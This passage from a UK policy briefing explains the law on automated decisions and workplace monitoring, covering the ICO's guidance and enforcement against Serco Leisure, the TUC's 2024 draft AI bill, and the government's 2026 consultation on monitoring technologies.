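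The ICO gathered its evidence for "Recruitment rewired" while the old ban was still in force, and the ban had evidently not stopped employers from letting software reject people. This weakens the claim that the 2025 Act removed a protection that worked. It also supports the critics' concerns about enforcement, because employers who overlooked the ban could overlook safeguards too.

### Guidance still in draft

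The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles alongside the study and consulted on it until 29 May 2026. On 30 September the Information Commission replaced the ICO, so a board now runs the regulator instead of a single commissioner who held all its powers. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) says that the regulator's role and powers stay the same, and its publications still use the initials ICO.

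The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final guidance on automated decisions for "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, under regulations that came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. It was still collecting evidence for the code in November. The regulator will take the code into account when it enforces the law, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

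### How common is monitoring?

*Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation paper on workplace monitoring technologies, says that one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity in 2025, up from one in five employers in 2023. These figures do not show a rise, because they measure different things. The 2025 figure comes from a survey of managers about their organisations. The 2023 figure comes from an ICO survey of the public, in which 19% of people believed that an employer had monitored them, so it leaves out monitoring that workers didn't know about.

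Other estimates of monitoring range from 20% to 85%. The government attributes this range to differences in definitions, in the technologies and sectors covered, and in people's awareness. A survey will produce a much higher figure if it includes door passes and clocking-in systems than if it covers only keystrokes or webcams. In the ICO's research, people who suspected monitoring most often mentioned timekeeping and access (40%), followed by work emails and messages (25%). The government concludes that the extent of monitoring is unclear, though it seems particularly common in ride-hailing, delivery and logistics.

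### What an employer must do before it monitors staff

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR apply only when a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, for example by dismissing a worker for a low activity score. They do not restrict monitoring by a camera or a keystroke logger, because collecting data is not a decision. The general rules of the UK GDPR apply to monitoring.

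An employer needs a lawful basis for processing workers' data. Consent seldom provides one, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing, so private employers usually rely on legitimate interests. Suppose a company wants to know whether its home-based staff start work on time. That purpose is legitimate, and the company could check log-in times. It could also take webcam pictures every ten minutes, but these would show people's homes and perhaps their children. The company could not justify the pictures as necessary, because log-in times would provide the same information less intrusively. Even the log-in records could become disproportionate if the company kept them for years or used them to study when people took breaks.

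Employers must also tell staff what data they collect and why. Under the ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring, employers may monitor staff secretly only in exceptional circumstances, such as when telling them would prevent the investigation of a suspected crime.

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires employers to complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk to people. The employer must describe the system and its purpose, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to workers, and explain how it will reduce them. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of workers or their representatives. If a high risk remains, it must consult the regulator, the ICO, before going ahead. The same duty covers high-risk recruitment tools. Not every employer in "Recruitment rewired" had completed an assessment before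 using such tools, and many of the assessments the ICO saw lacked required elements. Employers do not have to publish their assessments, so workers may never see them.

### The right to private life

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers private life and correspondence. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, it directly binds public authorities such as councils, police forces and NHS trusts. Someone who works for a private company cannot sue the company under that Act for breaching Article 8.

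Article 8 still influences cases against private employers, because courts and tribunals are public authorities and must interpret legislation in line with the Convention where they can. In *X v Y* (2004) the Court of Appeal confirmed that this duty applies to unfair dismissal claims. A tribunal may therefore have to consider an employee's privacy when it decides whether a dismissal based on monitoring was fair.

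Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights illustrate the limits on workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a private company read an engineer's messages on a work account, including some to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using the account for personal purposes. The court found a breach of Article 8 because the Romanian courts had not properly examined whether he knew the extent of the monitoring in advance, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket hid cameras at its checkouts for ten days after discovering large stock losses. The court found no breach because the employer had good reason to suspect serious theft and had limited where and for how long it filmed.

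### Serco Leisure

In February 2024, in its best-known action over workplace monitoring, the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and the trusts it worked with to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to check staff attendance. The company used the system to record when staff came and went and to work out their pay. It covered more than 2,000 people at 38 sites.

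Biometric data that identify a person are special category data, so Serco needed an additional legal condition as well as a lawful basis. Serco argued that staff could misuse sign-in sheets and cards. The ICO replied that Serco had not shown why it needed biometrics when it could use ID cards or fobs, or discipline anyone who cheated. Serco had also not offered staff a clear alternative, and the ICO thought the imbalance of power made staff unlikely to feel able to refuse.

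The ICO gave the organisations three months to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep, but did not fine them. Employees did not have to prove financial loss or discrimination for the scanning to stop.

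## What did unions and others propose, and what has the government done?

When the Library published its briefing, the government had no plan for a law on AI at work. Its White Paper of March 2023 set out five principles and left existing regulators, such as the ICO, to apply them in their own fields. CMS's *Is the UK’s “pro-innovation” approach to AI regulation sustainable?*, a law firm's commentary, lists them:

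- AI systems should be safe, secure and dependable;
- people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how it reaches its results;
- the results should be fair;
- someone should be responsible for each system;
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

The principles had no legal force of their own, so a job applicant could not sue an employer for breaching them. Lucy Powell, who spoke for Labour on digital policy, complained that the plan would take months or years to have any effect, while people were already using ChatGPT.

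Meanwhile, the EU was writing a binding law, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024. The Act classes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and staff monitoring as high-risk, and puts duties on both the companies that develop such systems and the employers that use them. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those duties to December 2027.

The briefing also covered a 2021 proposal for an Accountability for Algorithms Act from the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, an informal group of MPs and peers. According to Whittaker, in *AI in the workplace*, the Act's central duty would have required public and private organisations to assess a system's effects on workers, including on equality, from the earliest stage of design. Private employers would then have had a duty similar to the one South Wales Police breached with its facial recognition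 software. The group also wanted workers to see these assessments, and a forum of digital regulators to be able to suspend a tool.

### From the TUC's legal report to Whitley's bill

The TUC's 2021 legal report was more detailed and made 17 recommendations. Allen and Masters advised the TUC to seek amendments to existing laws, because those laws already gave some protection and Parliament had long reformed employment law by adding to it.

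They wanted the new rules to cover "high risk" uses of AI, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects on a worker. The wording echoes the old Article 22, but their test would have applied however much a human was involved, so an employer could not have avoided it by having a manager approve whatever the software recommended. Workers would have had a right to a personal explanation of such decisions and to a review by a human. They also said employers should not use a tool that nobody could explain.

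Another recommendation was a right not to suffer because of inaccurate data, whatever a person's employment status or length of service. Under this right, a driver who was not an employee could have brought a claim if an app had penalised them for lateness because of a faulty GPS record.

Allen and Masters also accepted that employers often buy tools they cannot inspect. They proposed that claimants should be able to sue anyone in the supply chain, from the developer to the employer. Each could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. Employers already have this defence when an employee discriminates against someone.

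Whitley's bill of 17 May 2023 took up many of these ideas. According to Hansard, he said it would require employers to consult staff and unions before introducing AI, and to publish audits of its effects on equality. It would also have reversed the burden of proof in discrimination claims about AI decisions. The Commons let him introduce the bill without a vote, which is usual for a backbencher's bill and does not mean the government supports it.

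MPs were due to debate the bill on 24 November, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in October, according to Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI*.

### The TUC's draft bill of 2024

The TUC published a draft bill on 18 April 2024, eight months after the Library's briefing. Allen and Masters wrote it, with comments from a committee that included unions, academics, MPs from several parties and the technology trade body techUK, but the policy was the TUC's alone. In *The AI Bill project* (2024), the TUC named four gaps in existing law: too little transparency, weak protection against discriminatory algorithms, employers' greater power over data, and a lack of consultation.

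Most of the bill's duties would apply when an employer uses AI for "high-risk decision-making". Allen and Masters's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* defines this as any decision "taken or supported by" an AI system that could have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "supported" means the bill would apply even where a manager made the final choice. The bill also lists decisions that count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. CMS notes that these include disciplinary steps, dismissals and capability assessments.

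**Transparency.** An employer would have to complete a "Workplace AI Risk Assessment" before starting high-risk decision-making. The assessment would describe the system's logic, the data it uses, how the employer will check its accuracy, and the risks to health and safety, equality, privacy and data protection. The employer would have to repeat the assessment at least every 12 months and record how often people had changed the system's decisions. It would also have to share the assessment with staff, whereas it can keep a data protection impact assessment private. The employer would also keep a register of its AI systems and let workers and job applicants read it.

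Someone disadvantaged by a decision could ask for a free written explanation, which the employer would normally have to give within 28 days. They could also ask a trained person with the power to change the decision to reconsider it. But the employer could refuse an explanation if it was "not reasonably practicable" to provide one. This is weaker than the proposal in the 2021 report, which would have barred tools that can't be explained from high-risk decisions. The same exception appears in the clause on human reconsideration. It makes little sense there, because a person can reconsider an application without knowing how the software scored it, and it may be a drafting error.

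Under the bill, the employer would have to discuss the risk assessment with affected staff at least a month before using the system. It would also have to consult a recognised union or, if there was none, employee representatives. The bill copies the existing rules on collective redundancies, under which the two sides must try to reach agreement but the employer can go ahead without it.

Under one proposal, a union could ask an employer for the data about its members that the employer uses in AI decisions, going back up to a year. The employer would normally anonymise the data. With several hundred scores, a union could check whether older or part-time workers consistently did worse, which an individual can't do from their own score alone.

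**Discrimination.** If an employer had relied on AI, the bill would remove the claimant's initial burden of proof, which Efobi failed to meet in his claim against Royal Mail. The employer would lose unless it showed that no discrimination had occurred. The woman in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants would no longer need the pass rates, which only the employer had. The bill would also expressly cover targeted job adverts, which would help women who never learn that a vacancy existed.

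In return, employers would get a new defence if they had not created or modified the system, had audited it for discrimination at every stage of its development before using it, and had safeguards in place afterwards. Those stages begin with the collection of training data, so few employers could complete the audit without the supplier's help. The defence could also mean that a woman rejected by a biased tool loses her claim against an employer that met these conditions and has to pursue the supplier under other parts of the Equality Act.

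Under the bill, a dismissal would be automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making. The employer would have to prove that its reliance was fair, and the employee would not need any minimum length of service. The bill does not define unfair reliance, but it would require tribunals to consider whether the employer had met its duties on risk assessment, consultation, explanation and review. This part covers only employees, so a courier classed as a worker rather than an employee could demand an explanation for losing access to an app but could not claim unfair dismissal.

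**Emotion recognition.** The bill would forbid employers to use emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions that could harm a worker or applicant. An employer could not, for example, reject a candidate because software judged her face unenthusiastic. Computer Weekly calls this a complete ban, but employers could still use the technology where doing so could not harm anyone. The TUC presents the rule as a "red line" rather than as the answer to one of its four gaps, and CMS points out that scientists dispute whether the technology can recognise emotions accurately.

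The bill would also give workers a right to ignore work messages outside agreed hours. The TUC justifies this as protection against AI making work more intense, but CMS found it slightly out of place in a bill about AI, since employers can send messages outside those hours without using AI.

### Objections to the draft bill

Lawyers' main practical objection was the workload. CMS warned of a substantial administrative burden, much of which people would have to handle. In the ICO's recruitment study, one company received about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If a tenth of the rejected applicants asked for an explanation and a reconsideration, the company would have to provide about 990 of each. The drafters allowed ministers to exempt employers with fewer than ten staff from several duties, and employers could refuse vexatious or excessive requests, but neither provision would help the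 large recruiters that use these tools most.

CMS also asked whether legislating this early risks fixing the rules before anyone knows what AI can do. The Conservative government took a similar view. Taylor Wessing's *Law, AI and the workplace* (2024) quotes the government's position that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", once people understood the risks better. Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* reports that ministers had no plans for such a law at the time.

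The argument for waiting is stronger for new kinds of AI than for the practices the TUC's bill covers. Employers had been using software to screen CVs and score staff for years, and the proposed duties to assess, consult and explain do not depend on how a particular model works. The public seemed to want at least some of these duties. In a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults for the TUC in April 2024, 69% said employers should have to consult staff before introducing technologies such as AI, and 86% opposed using AI to make decisions about firing people.

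### Labour's pledge becomes a consultation

Labour promised much less than the TUC's bill proposed. Under its *Plan to Make Work Pay*, the party's programme for employment law at the 2024 election, employers that wanted to introduce "surveillance technologies" would have to consult and negotiate with unions or, where there was no union, elected staff representatives. The TUC's response to the UK government consultation quotes the pledge, including the words "at a minimum", which suggest that Labour saw it as a starting point.

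After winning the election, Labour committed to consulting on the subject. The Employment Rights Act 2025 did not include the promised duty. On 8 July 2026 the government opened a consultation, which ran until 30 September, on what it now called workplace monitoring technologies.

The new term covers monitoring and also software that allocates shifts or scores performance, whether or not that software uses AI. In this respect the consultation is wider than the TUC's bill. But the UK government defines the technologies as tools that handle information about workers and their activities, which does not appear to include software that screens job applicants. That use of AI has caused most of the concern about bias.

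The consultation paper proposes eight principles of good practice, such as explaining the purpose of monitoring and choosing the least intrusive method. For example, an employer that only wants to know overall productivity should probably use anonymous totals instead of tracking individuals. The paper also offers three ways to promote the principles.

| | Option A: statutory code | Option B: duty to consult and negotiate | Option C: guidance |
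|---|---|---|---|
| New legal duty for employers | None | Yes, before they introduce monitoring and perhaps before they change it | None |
| If an employer ignores it | A tribunal may adjust compensation by up to 25% if the worker wins another claim | Staff or their representatives could complain to a tribunal | No new remedy |
| How it would take effect | A minister issues a code with Parliament's approval | Parliament passes a new Act | The government publishes it |

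#### Option A: a statutory code

The paper illustrates the code with an employer that introduces keystroke logging without explaining what it is for, and later uses the data to dismiss someone. A tribunal that found the dismissal unfair and awarded £20,000 could raise the award to as much as £25,000 if it also found that the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code. If the dismissal was fair, the employee would get nothing for the breach.

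The government acknowledges that the code would create no right to consultation and would have legal effect only when someone won a claim of another kind. Workers who are not employees can bring fewer such claims, so many drivers and couriers would benefit less. Ministers also worry that the code and its separate guidance would add to rules that employers already find confusing.

#### Option B: a duty to consult and negotiate

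Option B is closest to Labour's pledge and is the only one that would legally oblige employers to talk to staff before the monitoring begins. As with redundancies, employers would have to try to reach agreement but would not generally need it. The paper includes a question on what should happen if representatives object, and one of the possible answers is that employers could not proceed without agreement in specified high-risk cases. That would amount to a veto, which the TUC's bill did not include.

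The government's main concern is when employers would have to consult staff about monitoring. A redundancy programme has a clear beginning, but employers often introduce monitoring gradually through trials and software updates. A supplier might add a productivity score to a scheduling app that staff have used for years, and the law would have to specify whether that was a new system, a significant change or neither. Consultation might never end if every update counted, but if few did, employers could introduce intrusive monitoring in small steps.

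The paper adds that smaller firms may lack the staff to run a consultation, that delays could discourage useful technology, and that a new Act would take longer than a code or guidance. Platform workers are also hard to consult because they are scattered and often have no union or elected representatives.

#### Option C: guidance

Guidance would be the quickest option to produce and the easiest to update, and it could include examples for different sectors. The government itself says guidance would probably have the least influence on employers with little interest in good practice. The ICO's recruitment study supports that doubt, because employers that overlook binding rules have even less reason to read voluntary advice.

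The government says it has no settled preference. It could combine the options or choose none of them, since "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence does not show a clear problem. The measure Labour described as a minimum in 2024 is now one of several options.

Even Option B would directly address only one of the four gaps the TUC identified. It would give staff a say before monitoring starts, and probably more information about it, but it would not change the burden of proof in discrimination cases or give unions a general right to data.

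### How unions and lawyers responded

In its response on 28 September, the TUC welcomed the consultation and said technology can be introduced fairly and effectively only by negotiating with workers. It cited a survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions on technology. The survey dates from 2020 and covers only one union's members, so it is a limited guide to workplaces in 2026.

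The Communication Workers Union (CWU), whose members include postal and telecoms workers, strongly supported Option B. In a letter in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026), the union's head of research says consultation should come before the employer makes its final decision to buy a system, because staff have little influence once the company has signed a contract. The CWU would accept a code only as a supplement to a legal duty, and considers guidance alone insufficient.

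The CWU also asked for measures that none of the three options includes, such as giving workers ownership interests in the data about them and a share of any productivity gains through better pay or shorter hours. It accepts that monitoring can help with safety, training and fraud prevention, but says its members' experience of it has been overwhelmingly negative. It expects businesses to oppose Option B.

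Gillham, Pati and Alam (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, ask in *Monitoring Technologies in UK Workplaces* whether the proposals would make the law clearer or simply more complex. This concern applies most obviously to Option A, which would add a code and guidance to data protection law and the ICO's guidance on monitoring. A duty to consult would be new, but employers would at least know what they had to do once Parliament had defined when the duty began.

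### The position in December 2026

No general AI law has superseded these proposals. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a wider AI bill after Whitley's had lapsed, but his bill lapsed too at the 2024 election. In its first King's Speech that July, the Labour government promised to seek legislation on the companies developing the most powerful models, but this would not have dealt directly with how employers use software. When the government set out the law on workplace monitoring in July 2026, it listed data protection, employment, equality, human rights, and health and safety law, but no AI statute.

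The government has said it will publish a response to the monitoring consultation once it has analysed the submissions. On 3 December, Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, still described the matter as under consideration.
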